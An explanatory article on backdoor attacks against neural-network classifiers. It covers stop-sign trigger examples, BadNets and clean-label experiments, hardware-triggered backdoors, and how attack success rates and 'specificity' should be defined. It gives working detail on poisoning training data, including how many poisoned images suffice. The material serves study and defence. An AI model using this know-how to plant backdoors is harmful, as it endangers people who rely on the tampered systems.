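# Backdoor attacks on neural networks and how to measure the effort they take

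## What a backdoor in a neural network is

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden behaviour that an attacker puts into the network and that a certain pattern in the input, the trigger, activates. The network gives the answers its owner expects unless the trigger is present, in which case it gives a wrong one. In a common illustration, the trigger is a sticker on a stop sign. A driver and an ordinary network still recognise the stop sign, but the backdoored network labels it as a speed-limit sign. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) dates the first demonstrations on deep networks to 2017. Much of the work since then concerns networks that sort images into categories, though researchers have also planted backdoors in systems that handle speech, text and malware.

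### How a classifier gets its labels

An image classifier takes an image's pixels as a list of numbers and returns one number for each possible class, usually read as a probability. The class with the highest number becomes the label. For example, a traffic-sign classifier might return 0.96 for "stop", 0.03 for "speed limit" and 0.01 for "warning", so the label is "stop". The label is written $F_\theta(x) = \arg\max f_\theta(x)$, where $x$ is the image, $f_\theta(x)$ is the list of probabilities and $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, most of which are weights. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds constants, and passes the result through a fixed non-linear function to the next layer. A designer chooses the network's architecture, meaning the number and size of its layers, and training sets the weights, of which there can be millions.

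Training starts from a collection of images, each paired with its correct label. A loss function $L$ assigns a penalty that grows as the network's output moves away from the label, and the training algorithm looks for weights that make the total penalty small:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i L(f_\theta(x_i), y_i).$$

A network learns to recognize stop signs from labeled examples, not from a written rule that they are red and octagonal. The training algorithm keeps whatever weights reduce the penalty, so the network can learn any pattern in the examples that predicts the label, including one that a person would never have chosen.

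A small penalty on the training images is weak evidence of quality, because a large network can memorise them. The owner therefore keeps some labelled images out of training and measures accuracy on those. In *BadNets*, the paper that introduced the attack, Gu, Liu and colleagues treat this check as the owner's main protection. In their scenario, the owner sends the training job to a contractor she does not fully trust, and she accepts the network only if its accuracy on her held-out images reaches a threshold $a^*$. The threshold might come from her knowledge of the task, a simpler model she trained herself, or a contract. Her held-out images are all ordinary. She does not know that the attacker's sticker matters, so she has no reason to include a stop sign with the sticker on it.

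### The two conditions

Gu and colleagues define a backdoored network by two conditions. The accuracy condition concerns clean accuracy, the share of inputs without a trigger that the network classifies correctly: it must reach the owner's threshold. The trigger condition concerns inputs that carry the trigger: the network must give them a different label from the one an honestly trained network would give. If $P(x) = 1$ means that the trigger is present in $x$, then

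$$A(F_{adv}, D_{valid}) \ge a^* \quad\text{and}\quad F_{adv}(x) \ne F_{\theta^*}(x) \text{ whenever } P(x) = 1,$$

where $F_{adv}$ is the attacker's network, $A$ is accuracy, and $D_{valid}$ is the set of held-out images. The definition covers an attacker who wants one particular wrong label as well as an attacker who will take any wrong label.

Since no real attack works on every input, experimenters relax the trigger condition and report an attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that produce the result the attacker wants. The accuracy condition also has a stricter version. Guo and colleagues require the backdoored network to be about as accurate as an honestly trained one, whatever the owner's threshold. The difference can matter when comparing results. If an honestly trained network would score 97 per cent and the owner asks for 90, the threshold version lets the backdoored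 network be up to seven points less accurate, while the stricter version allows almost no loss.

The comparison with an honest network rules out some things that look like backdoors. A sticker large enough to hide the whole sign would cause errors in any classifier, so those errors aren't evidence of tampering. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) excludes such cases by requiring that a trigger, even a plainly visible one, leave the image's true label unchanged. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) describes a subtler case, using a mathematical model in which a trigger can happen to push an image from its own class towards the target class. If that trigger is strong enough, it fools the clean classifier almost every time without any poisoning, so the paper does not count it as a backdoor. A high attack success rate is therefore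 hard to interpret until someone has run the same triggered images through an honestly trained network.

A trigger should also be rare in ordinary use. If half the stop signs in a city already had yellow stickers, people would soon notice the fault. The glossary of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks, includes this requirement.

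### Why one network can hold both behaviours

Gu and colleagues describe the backdoor an attacker would build if there were no constraints. A small second network runs alongside the normal one and checks only for the trigger, and a final layer switches to the wrong label whenever the second network detects it. The owner specified the architecture, so she would notice the extra parts. The attacker therefore has to get the same effect by changing only the weights of the existing layers.

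Ordinary training can do this for the attacker. A poisoned sample is a training example that the attacker has altered, in the simplest case a photograph of a stop sign with the sticker added and the label changed to "speed limit". Once such samples are in the training set, the total penalty has two parts:

$$\sum_{\text{clean}} L(f_\theta(x_i), y_i) + \sum_{\text{poisoned}} L(f_\theta(\tilde{x}_j), \tilde{y}_j),$$

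where $\tilde{x}_j$ is an altered image and $\tilde{y}_j$ its label. An honest trainer running standard software will minimise the whole sum. The poisoned part shrinks if the network connects the sticker with "speed limit", and the clean part need not suffer, because no clean image contains the sticker.

For example, suppose a toy classifier has two features. The feature $o$ is $+1$ for an octagonal sign and $-1$ for any other shape, and $q$ is 1 if the sign has a sticker and 0 otherwise. The classifier answers "stop" when the score $o + kq$ is positive and "speed limit" when it is negative. Clean images all have $q = 0$, so $k$ does not affect their scores. The poisoned samples have $o = 1$, $q = 1$ and the label "speed limit", so fitting them requires $1 + k$ to be negative. Setting $k = -3$ fits every training example, since a clean stop sign scores $1$, a clean speed-limit sign scores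 $-1$, and a stop sign with a sticker scores $-2$.

Manoj and Blum prove a general version of this for two-class problems. Suppose that clean data leave some of the model's features unused, and that the trigger changes an unused feature and no others. If the attacker supplies enough poisoned samples, a learner that fits its training set perfectly will, with high probability, misclassify most triggered inputs. In their theorem, the number of poisoned samples that suffices depends on the model's complexity and the attacker's target success rate. It does not depend on the amount of clean data, so the poisoned share of the training set can become tiny as clean data are added. With enough unused dimensions, even a randomly chosen direction works as a trigger, so the attacker does not need to know what the clean data look like.

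They describe the result as "learning two classifiers in one", and they measure a model's capacity for this with a quantity called memorisation capacity, which is roughly the number of separate groups of irrelevant inputs the model can label arbitrarily while still labelling all normal inputs correctly. Some natural learning problems have no such capacity, so the attack cannot succeed on them. The proofs assume that a perfect classifier exists and that training finds one that fits all the data. These assumptions hold only approximately for photographs.

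In the toy classifier the sticker was already available as a feature. A deep network has to build its own features from pixels, and Seddik and Seddik study what that changes, using a model small enough to solve exactly. It is a single neuron,

$$f(x) = w^\top x + \tfrac{\beta}{2}(u^\top x)^2 + c,$$

in which the squared term responds to how far an input lies along the direction $u$. Trained on clean data from two symmetric bell-shaped clusters, the neuron has $\beta = 0$ and the squared term is absent. Poisoned samples switch it on. If $u$ lines up with the trigger, the term acts as a trigger detector and pushes triggered inputs towards the attacker's label, while clean accuracy changes only in proportion to the square of the poisoned share, which is very little when that share is small.

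The detector makes the attack easier. Let $\pi$ be the poisoned share of one class and $\alpha$ the strength of the trigger. As $\pi$ shrinks, the $\alpha$ required for the attack grows as $\pi^{-1/2}$ in a purely linear model, but only as $\pi^{-1/4}$ in a model with a detector. Cutting the poisoned share by a factor of 10,000 thus requires a trigger 100 times stronger in the linear model and 10 times stronger with the detector. In simulations fitted to images of handwritten digits, with 1 per cent of a class poisoned and the same trigger, the attack succeeded 97 per cent of the time with the detector and 15 per cent without it. These results come from an idealised case in which $u$ points exactly along the trigger. When training chose the direction instead, its overlap with the trigger was 0.6 to 0.95 of the maximum. That supports the mechanism, but the exponents are a poor basis for estimating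 the effort of attacking a full-sized network.

### Adversarial examples and other poisoning

An adversarial example is an input altered to fool an honestly trained network. It can look like a backdoor attack, since both may involve a sticker on a stop sign. The maker of an adversarial example has to find a pattern that exploits a weakness the network already has, whereas a backdoor attacker can pick almost any pattern, such as a yellow Post-it note, and make the network respond to it.

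To use that freedom, the attacker needs access at two different times. Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoor attacks as the only attacks in the literature that need control over both training data and test data. An estimate of the attacker's effort is therefore too low if it covers the poisoning but leaves out the work of putting the sticker on the sign.

The two techniques can also overlap. Guo and colleagues describe an attack whose trigger is itself an adversarial perturbation, a faint pattern computed to fool a similar network. Some of the triggered images might have fooled the target network even without poisoning, which is another reason to test them on a network trained on clean data.

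Other poisoning attacks use no trigger. Some aim to make the network worse for everybody. Researchers have done this to a spam filter by sending it spam stuffed with words from legitimate mail, which made the filter block more legitimate messages. Vassilev and colleagues note that standard performance measures usually reveal such an attack because accuracy drops. A backdoor is designed to pass those measures. Their taxonomy also includes targeted poisoning, which changes the network's answer on a few particular inputs without a trigger. This differs from a targeted backdoor, which uses a trigger to force a chosen label.

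### Where an attacker can interfere

The training data may be the easiest place to reach. An attacker can put poisoned images on the internet and wait for somebody to collect them, without contacting the trainer. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, mention a more indirect route, in which the attacker puts stickers on real stop signs and hopes that photographs of them will end up in a training set. Whoever labels those photographs will presumably write "stop", so the attacker would need a method that works with correct labels, and such methods typically take more poisoned samples. Vassilev and colleagues list Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal as documented cases of poisoning outside the laboratory. None of the three, as they describe them, involved a hidden trigger, so estimates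 of the effort a backdoor takes have to rely on experiments.

An attacker who controls the training process, such as a dishonest contractor, can poison the data and can also change settings like the learning rate or replace the loss function with one written to make the backdoor easier to learn. Someone other than the contractor can interfere with the process by tampering with a software library that the trainer uses.

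An attacker can interfere in a third place, the finished weights, by editing them directly or by uploading a backdoored network to a public repository as if it were a normal one. Users often retrain part of a downloaded network for their own task, so the backdoor has to survive the retraining. Gu and colleagues regard this attack as harder than one on a user who runs the network as delivered.

Finally, an attacker can target the machine that runs the network, without touching the training or the stored file. *ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026) exploits an electrical weakness in memory chips that lets one program flip bits belonging to another, and uses it to change the weights of an honestly trained network while it is in use. In tests on small image classifiers and three memory chips, the attack reached success rates close to 90 per cent with clean accuracy above 83 per cent. An owner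 who requires 90 per cent clean accuracy would reject a network that scored 83, but her check would miss this drop because she ran it before the attack. The attacker needs a program on the same machine, full knowledge of the network and a map of the chip's weak cells.

Backdoors can also use hardware in other ways. Different processors compute very slightly different numbers from the same network. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026) describes how an attacker can manipulate a model so that these differences cause it to misclassify selected inputs on only one type of device. An engineer who examines the same input on a development machine with a different type of processor finds nothing wrong. *HAMLOCK* (2025) describes an attack split between the hardware and the model, which keeps changes to the weights minimal.

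### How much must the attacker do?

The effort a backdoor attack takes depends on the point of entry, since posting images online and mapping a memory chip are very different jobs. It also depends on what the attacker wants. Suppose that a backdoored sign classifier labels 60 per cent of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs, 38 per cent as warning signs and 2 per cent correctly. The success rate is 60 per cent for an attacker who needs the car to read a speed limit, but 98 per cent for one who only needs it to miss the stop sign. If both were aiming for 90 per cent, the same amount of work would be enough for the second attacker but not for the first. An assessor therefore cannot put a figure on the effort before writing down which outcomes count as success.

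## Stating what the attacker wants

The goal "make the car misread the sign" is too vague to measure because it doesn't specify which signs the car should misread, what it should mistake them for, or whether the attacker chooses that wrong reading when implanting the backdoor or later, when using it. Once an assessor specifies all three, the goal can be written as a formula, and anyone who has the network and some triggered images can calculate how often the attack achieves it.

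### Which inputs, which label, and when

An image's source class is the class it really belongs to. A source-agnostic backdoor works on images from every class, so the attacker's sticker makes the network classify any sign as a speed-limit sign. With a source-specific backdoor, the sticker might work on stop signs but need not affect warning signs. Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, call these backdoors class-agnostic and class-specific, and note that most attacks and defences deal with the class-agnostic kind. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *An Adaptive Black-box Backdoor Detection Method for Deep Neural Networks*, use "universal" and "constrained" for much the same distinction. *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors, without the Training Set* (2019) points out that in a task with $K$ classes, an attacker with one target label can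 choose any number of source classes from one to $K-1$, which is every class except the target.

An attacker who wants cars to run stop signs may not care what the sticker does to warning signs. A source-agnostic backdoor is enough for that attacker, and an assessor who assumes a source-specific one may count work that the attack does not need. Sometimes the attacker does need the sticker to have no effect on other signs, perhaps to avoid notice. The assessor should then separately measure the share of triggered images from the other classes that the network still labels correctly.

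The most common choice of wrong label is all-to-one, in which triggered images of every class get the same label $t$. An all-to-all backdoor gives each class its own wrong label. Gu and colleagues built one for handwritten digits that labeled a triggered 0 as 1, a triggered 1 as 2, and so on. They also built 90 source-specific backdoors, one for every way of mislabeling one digit as another. *DeBackdoor* (2025) writes the attacker's choice as a function $\phi$ that takes the true class $y$ and returns the label the attacker wants, which covers all of these designs. For all-to-one, $\phi(y) = t$ for every $y$. For the usual all-to-all attack on classes numbered from 0 to $K-1$, $\phi(y) = (y+1) \bmod K$.

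Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping*, sort the classes into $X$ groups and give each group its own target label. This covers all-to-one ($X = 1$), all-to-all ($X = K$) and the cases in between. The choice of $\phi$ greatly affects how well an attack works. In their tests of earlier attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, poisoning 0.2 per cent of the training set gave a success rate of 87.8 per cent with one target label and 43.8 per cent with ten. Both attacks are called "targeted", so an assessor also needs to know $\phi$.

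The attacker's goal can also be written as a list of pairs, each with a source class and a target label. *UMD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) defines a broad family of backdoors this way. The stop-sign attack is the single pair (stop, speed limit), and an attacker who wants to swap two labels lists two pairs. Under this definition, a class cannot be its own target, and no source class can appear twice, because the network cannot give the same triggered image two labels. Listing the pairs lets the assessor score each one separately and see whether any fail despite a good average.

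An untargeted backdoor has no $\phi$. Gu and colleagues count it as successful whenever the network misclassifies the triggered input. *CUBA* (Wu and Zhang, 2025) describes what it calls a narrow-range attack, which falls between targeted and untargeted attacks. The attacker names a set of acceptable wrong labels but doesn't choose among them. For example, an attacker who wants a car to speed might accept any speed limit higher than the real one.

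Most attackers who want a particular label fix it when they implant the backdoor. To keep the choice open, an attacker can implant several triggers, each tied to a different label, and choose the label later by choosing which trigger to use. Wang et al. and Xiang et al. both treat this as several all-to-one attacks in one network. An attack called Marksman generates a trigger for whichever label the attacker requests, though Wu and Zhang argue that it too amounts to many backdoors in one model, because choosing the label also fixes the trigger. If the attacker might want any of several labels, an assessor should measure the success rate for each label separately and report the lowest rate along with the average.

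| Backdoor | Inputs to be misclassified | Wrong label | When the attacker chooses the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-specific, targeted | One class or a few | One chosen label | At implanting |
| All-to-one | Every class except $t$ | $t$ | At implanting |
| All-to-all | Every class | The label assigned to that class | At implanting |
| Several triggers, several labels | Usually every class except the requested one | The label tied to the trigger | At use, from those implanted |
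| Untargeted | Every class, or chosen classes | Any label but the true one | Never |

### Turning the goal into a success rate

Let $D$ be a set of test images $x$ with true classes $y$, let $T(x)$ be the image with the trigger added, and let $F$ be the backdoored network. For an all-to-one backdoor, the attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs labelled $t$, counting only inputs whose true class is not $t$:

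$$\text{ASR}_{\text{one}} = \frac{|\{(x,y) \in D : y \ne t,\ F(T(x)) = t\}|}{|\{(x,y) \in D : y \ne t\}|}.$$

Riaz and Yu (2026) state the formula in this form in *Low-ASR Backdoors*. For a source-specific backdoor, the assessor replaces the condition $y \ne t$ in both the numerator and the denominator with the requirement that $y$ be one of the chosen source classes.

For an all-to-all backdoor, the network has to give each input the label assigned to its class:

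$$\text{ASR}_{\text{all}} = \frac{|\{(x,y) \in D : F(T(x)) = \phi(y)\}|}{|D|}.$$

A poisoned sample should count as a success only if the model gives it the label the attacker assigned to it. Wang and colleagues describe their success rate as the proportion of poisoned samples misclassified into "the target classes". In an all-to-all attack every class is a target class, so that wording, read loosely, would count any error as a success.

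For an untargeted backdoor, any label except the true one counts:

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{any}} = \frac{|\{(x,y) \in D : F(T(x)) \ne y\}|}{|D|}.$$

Wu and Zhang also call this quantity the attack success rate. *BadBone* (2026) uses that name only for targeted backdoors and calls the untargeted measure the misclassification rate, which is clearer. When a paper reports a "success rate" of 99 per cent, the reader has to check which formula it used.

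Suppose a classifier sorts signs into three classes (stop, speed limit and warning), and someone tests it on ten signs with the sticker. The table shows how the same ten outputs score under each goal. The all-to-one target is speed limit. The all-to-all assignment sends stop to speed limit, speed limit to warning, and warning to stop.

| Image | True class | Network's label | All-to-one | All-to-all | Untargeted |
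|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop | Speed limit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Stop | Speed limit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Stop | Warning | No | No | Yes |
| 4 | Stop | Stop | No | No | No |
| 5 | Speed limit | Speed limit | Not counted | No | No |
| 6 | Speed limit | Speed limit | Not counted | No | No |
| 7 | Speed limit | Warning | Not counted | Yes | Yes |
| 8 | Warning | Speed limit | Yes | No | Yes |
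| 9 | Warning | Speed limit | Yes | No | Yes |
| 10 | Warning | Stop | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Success rate** | | | **4 of 7 (57%)** | **4 of 10 (40%)** | **7 of 10 (70%)** |

An attacker who only wants the network to misread stop signs as speed limits has succeeded on two of four images, or 50 per cent. If any misreading of a stop sign counts, the attacker has succeeded on three of the four, or 75 per cent.

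Some papers leave the target class in the all-to-one calculation. *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* (2025) divides by all the triggered inputs, and Gao and colleagues' definition doesn't exclude the target class either. In the table, six of the ten images are classified as "speed limit", so including the target class raises the rate from 57 to 60 per cent. A network with no backdoor that classified all ten signs correctly would score 30 per cent, because three of them are real speed-limit signs. If all classes were equally common, it would score about 10 per cent with ten classes and about 1 per cent with a hundred, so the mistake matters most in tasks with few classes.

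The exclusion can also make a targeted rate higher than an untargeted one. With ten equally common classes, a flawless all-to-one backdoor scores 100 per cent on its own formula but only 90 per cent on the untargeted formula, because triggered images that already belong to the target class get their correct label. To compare the two goals fairly, an assessor has to score both on the same images. On the seven images in the table that are not speed-limit signs, the untargeted rate is six out of seven and the all-to-one rate is four out of seven. On a shared set of images, the untargeted rate cannot be lower than the targeted rate, because any image given the attacker's chosen wrong label also counts as misclassified.

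The untargeted formula inflates the success rate in a different way, by counting every ordinary mistake as a success. Gu and colleagues tested an honestly trained network on traffic signs. Its average accuracy was 90.0 per cent on signs without a yellow square and 82.0 per cent on signs with one, so the formula gives the square a success rate of 18 per cent on a network with no backdoor. The network they had backdoored to give random wrong labels was 1.3 per cent accurate on signs with the square, a success rate of 98.7 per cent, which should be compared with the 18 per cent for the honest network.

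Two of their results tables are easy to misread because a low number is good for the attacker in both but measures something different in each. For the digit attacks, they report error against the attacker's labels, so an average error of 0.56 per cent for the all-to-all backdoor means that it succeeded 99.44 per cent of the time. For the random-label attack on traffic signs, they report accuracy against the true labels.

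An attacker may also want the wrong labels to be unpredictable, which the untargeted formula does not test: a backdoor that sends every image to the same wrong label can get full marks. Wu and Zhang measure the spread with a dispersibility score,

$$\text{DS} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{j}\left(p_j - \frac{1}{H}\right)^2},$$

where $H$ is the number of target labels and $p_j$ is the share of successful attacks that produced label $j$. A perfectly even spread scores 1. The bottom of the scale depends on $H$. When every attack produces the same label, the score is 0.70 with ten labels and about 0.90 with a hundred, so a score of 0.90 can mean a fairly even spread in one task and no spread at all in another.

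### What "specificity" means

Papers on attacks often describe the attacker's goal by its "specificity", but they disagree on what the word refers to. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, use two terms. Attack specificity concerns which samples the attacker wants misclassified. A targeted attack is aimed at a particular set of samples, and an indiscriminate attack at any sample. Error specificity concerns the wrong label. An error-specific attacker wants one particular class, and an error-generic attacker accepts any class but the true one. A targeted attack can therefore be error-generic. Muñoz-González and colleagues warn in a footnote that an earlier paper used "targeted" and "indiscriminate" for the kind of error.

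*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of poisoning, keeps both distinctions but calls the first one sample-specific versus sample-generic. Its table of attacks labels backdoors sample-specific, presumably because they affect only inputs with the trigger. Even backdoors that work on every class get this label, so "sample-specific" here does not mean "source-specific". *Mithridates* (2023) instead uses "sample-specific" for an attack that generates a separate trigger for each input, and "targeted" for an attack that makes the model misclassify one specific input.

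*Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security* (Breier, Baldwin and colleagues, 2020) aims to help organisations that depend on machine learning manage the risk. It begins by classifying attacks by the attacker's knowledge, the attack's specificity, the time and effort it takes, and the attacker's goal. It defines attack specificity as the "amount" by which the attacker has to change what the model outputs. One attack may need only some misclassification, while another has to produce a particular result. Despite the name, this is close to what Muñoz-González and colleagues call error specificity, and it does not describe which samples the attacker is after.

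The 2020 definition refers to an amount without giving a unit, and the framework does not need one because it scores the organisation. The assessor states how important the task and the assets are, which sets the weights on evaluation factors covering the data, the model and the security controls. The assessor then rates how well the organisation has implemented each factor. A weighted average combines the ratings into scores for confidentiality, integrity and availability, and low scores point to weak or missing protections. The assessor does not have to work out how much harder it is to force a chosen label.

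Schröder and Breier (2024), in *RMF*, measure the attacker's effort by counting steps, where a step is a sub-goal the attacker must achieve. They credit a 2020 paper for attack specificity, but turn it from a category into the number of steps needed to carry out an attack that changes a label to a specific or random one. In their case study, attack specificity accounts for 5 of 21 steps. They also redefine "goal" as a count of steps, whereas in the 2020 paper it is what the attacker hopes to gain, such as disrupting a business or copying a model.

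Readers cannot tell the attacker's goal from a count of steps alone. A five-step attack could force a chosen label or accept any error, and an attack with a specificity of 6 is not "more specific" than one with a specificity of 5. Anyone reporting such a number should state the goal next to it.

"Random label" is also ambiguous. It can mean that the attacker draws one label at random and uses it for every poisoned sample, which produces an ordinary all-to-one backdoor with an arbitrary target. It can also mean that the attacker draws a new wrong label for each sample, as Gu and colleagues did with traffic signs, or only that any wrong output counts as success. The steps and the formula depend on the meaning, so an assessor needs to know which one the author meant.

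Mixing up the senses of specificity can push an estimate in either direction. Suppose a researcher calls an attack "specific" because it affects only stop signs, though any misreading will do. An assessor who takes the word in the 2024 sense will assume the attacker must force a particular label. In the ten-image example, that assessor would record a success rate of 50 per cent instead of 75, and might add steps the attacker never had to take. The attack then looks harder than it is, and the risk looks smaller. An assessor can also err the other way, by reading "indiscriminate" as "any wrong label" when the researcher meant "any input". If the attack is an all-to-one backdoor, the assessor will then count successes that are no use to the attacker, such as the stop sign that came out as a warning. It is safest to leave the word out and write the goal in full: "Triggered stop signs are to be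 labelled 'speed limit', a label fixed at implanting, in at least 90 per cent of cases."

### Tasks with only two classes

When there are only two classes, an attacker who wants a particular wrong label and an attacker who wants any wrong label are after the same result. A spam message carrying the trigger, for example, can only be mislabeled as "legitimate". Muñoz-González and colleagues note that error-specific attacks are plausible only in problems with more than two classes. Earlier work on poisoning had dealt with two-class problems, so they had to add error specificity to an existing framework.

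Even with two classes, the measured success rate depends on the choice of inputs. Letting spam through is an all-to-one goal, while also blocking legitimate mail makes it all-to-all. If half the test messages are spam, a perfect all-to-one backdoor scores 100 per cent on the all-to-one formula but 50 per cent on the untargeted formula applied to all the messages. The targeted and untargeted rates agree only if the assessor calculates both on the same source class.

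The difference between causing any error and forcing a chosen label grows quickly with the number of classes. Suppose an untargeted backdoor causes errors on 98 per cent of triggered images and spreads them evenly over the wrong labels. It produces any particular wrong label 49 per cent of the time with three classes, but only about 2 per cent of the time with 43, the number of outputs in the street-sign network that Schröder and Breier tested. The theorem by Manoj and Blum and the single-neuron model by Seddik and Seddik both deal with two classes, so neither can show whether forcing a chosen label takes more effort than causing any error.

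## Following an attack that forces a chosen label

An attacker can make a neural network classify stop signs with stickers on them as speed-limit signs by altering only its training data. The attack has five stages, and an estimate of the effort has to cover all of them.

The attacker first chooses a trigger, say a yellow square, and a target label, which fixes the functions $T$ and $\phi$ introduced above. The attacker adds the square to some training images of stop signs, then changes their labels to "speed limit". Next, the trainer trains the network on the mixture. The attacker may have no part in this step, and the attack can fail here, for example if the trainer crops the square out of the images. Finally, somebody has to present the trigger by putting a yellow square on a real stop sign.

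In most experiments, software carries out the last stage by pasting the trigger onto the test images. *FIGhost* (2025), which proposes fluorescent ink as a trigger for traffic signs, describes the difficulties of applying triggers outdoors. Triggers designed for digital images are hard to reproduce on real objects. A sticker on a sign affects every car that passes, so the attacker can't easily control when the attack happens, and someone has to return to remove it.

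### The training objective

With $T$ and $\phi$, the two-part penalty that the trainer's software minimises becomes

$$\sum_{(x,y)\in D_b} L\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big)\;+\sum_{(x,y)\in D_p} L\big(f_\theta(T(x)),\,\phi(y)\big).$$

$D_b$ is the set of clean training examples, and $D_p$ is the set of images the attacker picked, with their true classes. Both sums use the same loss function $L$. The first is low when the model labels clean images correctly, and the second is low when it gives triggered images the attacker's labels. In the stop-sign attack, $D_p$ contains only stop signs and $\phi(\text{stop})$ is "speed limit". In an all-to-one attack, $\phi(y)=t$ for every class.

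Gu and colleagues added triggered copies to the training set and kept the originals. The same stop sign therefore appears twice, once without the square and labelled "stop", and once with it and labelled "speed limit". The two images differ only in the square, so a network that fits both labels must be responding to it. The attack success rate measures how often the network also responds to the square on signs it has never seen.

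The usual loss is cross-entropy, $L=-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the example's label. Each example pushes up the score of its label with a strength of $1-p$. Suppose a network that has learned to recognise stop signs gives a stickered one a probability of 0.01 of being a speed-limit sign. If the label says "speed limit", the push is 0.99, close to the maximum. It stays strong until the network starts to use the sticker, so a few mislabelled images can have a large effect.

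The poisoning rate is $|D_p|/(|D_p|+|D_b|)$. Guo and colleagues also define a rate for each class, which is the poisoned share of the examples with a given label. The CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 images, 5,000 in each class, so 75 poisoned images are 0.15 per cent of the whole set and 1.5 per cent of one class if they are all in that class. An assessor who mistakes this class rate for the overall rate will think that the attack needs 750 images.

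### The BadNets experiments

Gu and colleagues followed their 2017 preprint with a longer version in 2019, which is the source of the results here.

The researchers first attacked a small network that recognised handwritten digits with 99.5 per cent accuracy. Their trigger was either a single bright pixel in the bottom-right corner or a small pattern of bright pixels there. They checked that this corner is always dark in clean images, so none could set off the backdoor. They used the single-pixel trigger in 90 attacks, each of which made a network misread one digit as another. Even the least successful, which turned 1 into 5, worked on 99.91 per cent of images with the trigger. The 90 backdoored networks had error rates of 0.45 to 0.67 per cent on clean images, compared with 0.5 per cent for the network without a backdoor.

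The all-to-all attack's failure rate was low, at 0.56 per cent, but at least six times that of any one-digit attack. Clean error did not rise. Digits are easy to classify, so the increase in failures from using ten different wrong labels may not be as small on harder tasks.

Gu and colleagues also varied the share of poisoned images, using 10, 33 and 50 per cent. As the share rose, the network gave more backdoored images the label the attacker intended, but it also misclassified more clean images. They did not look for the smallest share that would work, so their results don't show that the attack needs 10 per cent. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) repeated the attack on CIFAR-10 in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* and found that about 75 poisoned images were enough.

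Some of the digit attacks needed more than poisoned data. When training did not converge at first, Gu and colleagues changed settings such as the step size. A dishonest contractor can do that, but someone who only posts images online cannot.

The traffic-sign experiments used a network that locates a sign in a photograph and then labels it as a stop sign, a speed-limit sign or a warning sign. Gu and colleagues tried three triggers, each about the size of a Post-it note: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. Software pasted the trigger onto the lower part of each sign and scaled it to the sign's size. All figures in the table are percentages.

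| Network | Triggered stop signs labelled "speed limit" | Clean accuracy, average | Clean accuracy on speed-limit signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | – | 90.0 | 88.3 |
| Yellow square | 90.3 | 89.3 | 82.9 |
| Bomb | 94.2 | 87.1 | 76.3 |
| Flower | 93.7 | 90.2 | 84.7 |

The paper summarizes these results by saying that the attack succeeds more than 90 per cent of the time and lowers clean accuracy by less than 1 per cent. The success figure is right for all three triggers, but the accuracy figure is right only for the square and the flower, since the bomb lowered accuracy by 2.9 points. The loss was larger than average on speed-limit signs, the target class, where accuracy fell by 12 points with the bomb and by more than 5 with the square. An owner who checks accuracy class by class would therefore have a better chance of noticing the attack than one who checks only the average.

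Gu and colleagues also stuck a Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence. One photograph shows that the attack can work outdoors, but it doesn't give a success rate for different distances, angles and weather.

The random-label attack from the same study, which also used the yellow square, reduced accuracy on clean signs more. Accuracy was 86.4 per cent, compared with 89.3 per cent for the attack that used the square to force the label "speed limit". The randomness may not explain the difference, because the random-label attack covered all three kinds of sign, while the targeted one covered only stop signs.

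In the last experiment, a user downloads the backdoored US network and adapts it to Swedish signs, keeping the layers that extract visual features and retraining the rest on clean data. The abstract reports that the trigger then causes an average fall in accuracy of 25 per cent, but the basic attack had a smaller effect. The adapted network was 74.9 per cent accurate on clean Swedish signs and 61.6 per cent on triggered ones, a fall of 13.3 points, while a network without the backdoor, adapted in the same way, fell by 2.5 points. The larger effect appeared only after Gu and colleagues found the neurons that respond to the trigger and amplified them before releasing the network. At one level of amplification, accuracy on triggered signs was 45.1 per cent, about 25 points below the 70.2 per cent of the network without the backdoor. Accuracy on clean signs also fell, to 68.3 per cent.

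Any wrong label counts as a success in these Swedish figures, so they show that a backdoor can survive retraining but not that the attacker can still choose the label afterwards.

### Leaving the labels correct

A stop sign labelled "speed limit" looks wrong to anyone who checks it. Turner and colleagues tested how easily a trainer could find mislabelled images. They poisoned 100 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and trained a separate classifier on 1,024 clean ones. They then used this classifier to rank the whole training set by how badly each label fitted its image. The 300 images with the worst-fitting labels included about 20 of the poisoned ones, while a random sample of 300 would contain fewer than one on average.

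In a clean-label attack, the attacker puts the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class, so every label looks right. For example, to make a network mistake other things for birds, the attacker puts the trigger on photographs of birds. Turner and colleagues first tried this without any other change, and it hardly worked. Even when they added the trigger to a quarter of the target class's images, the success rate passed 50 per cent for only one of the ten target classes.

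This follows from the loss function. A network that is learning normally soon recognises most birds. If it gives a bird photograph a probability of 0.95 of being a bird, the gradient of the loss with respect to the bird score is only 0.05 in size, with or without a trigger in the corner. The bird's own features already predict the label, so training does little to connect the trigger with it.

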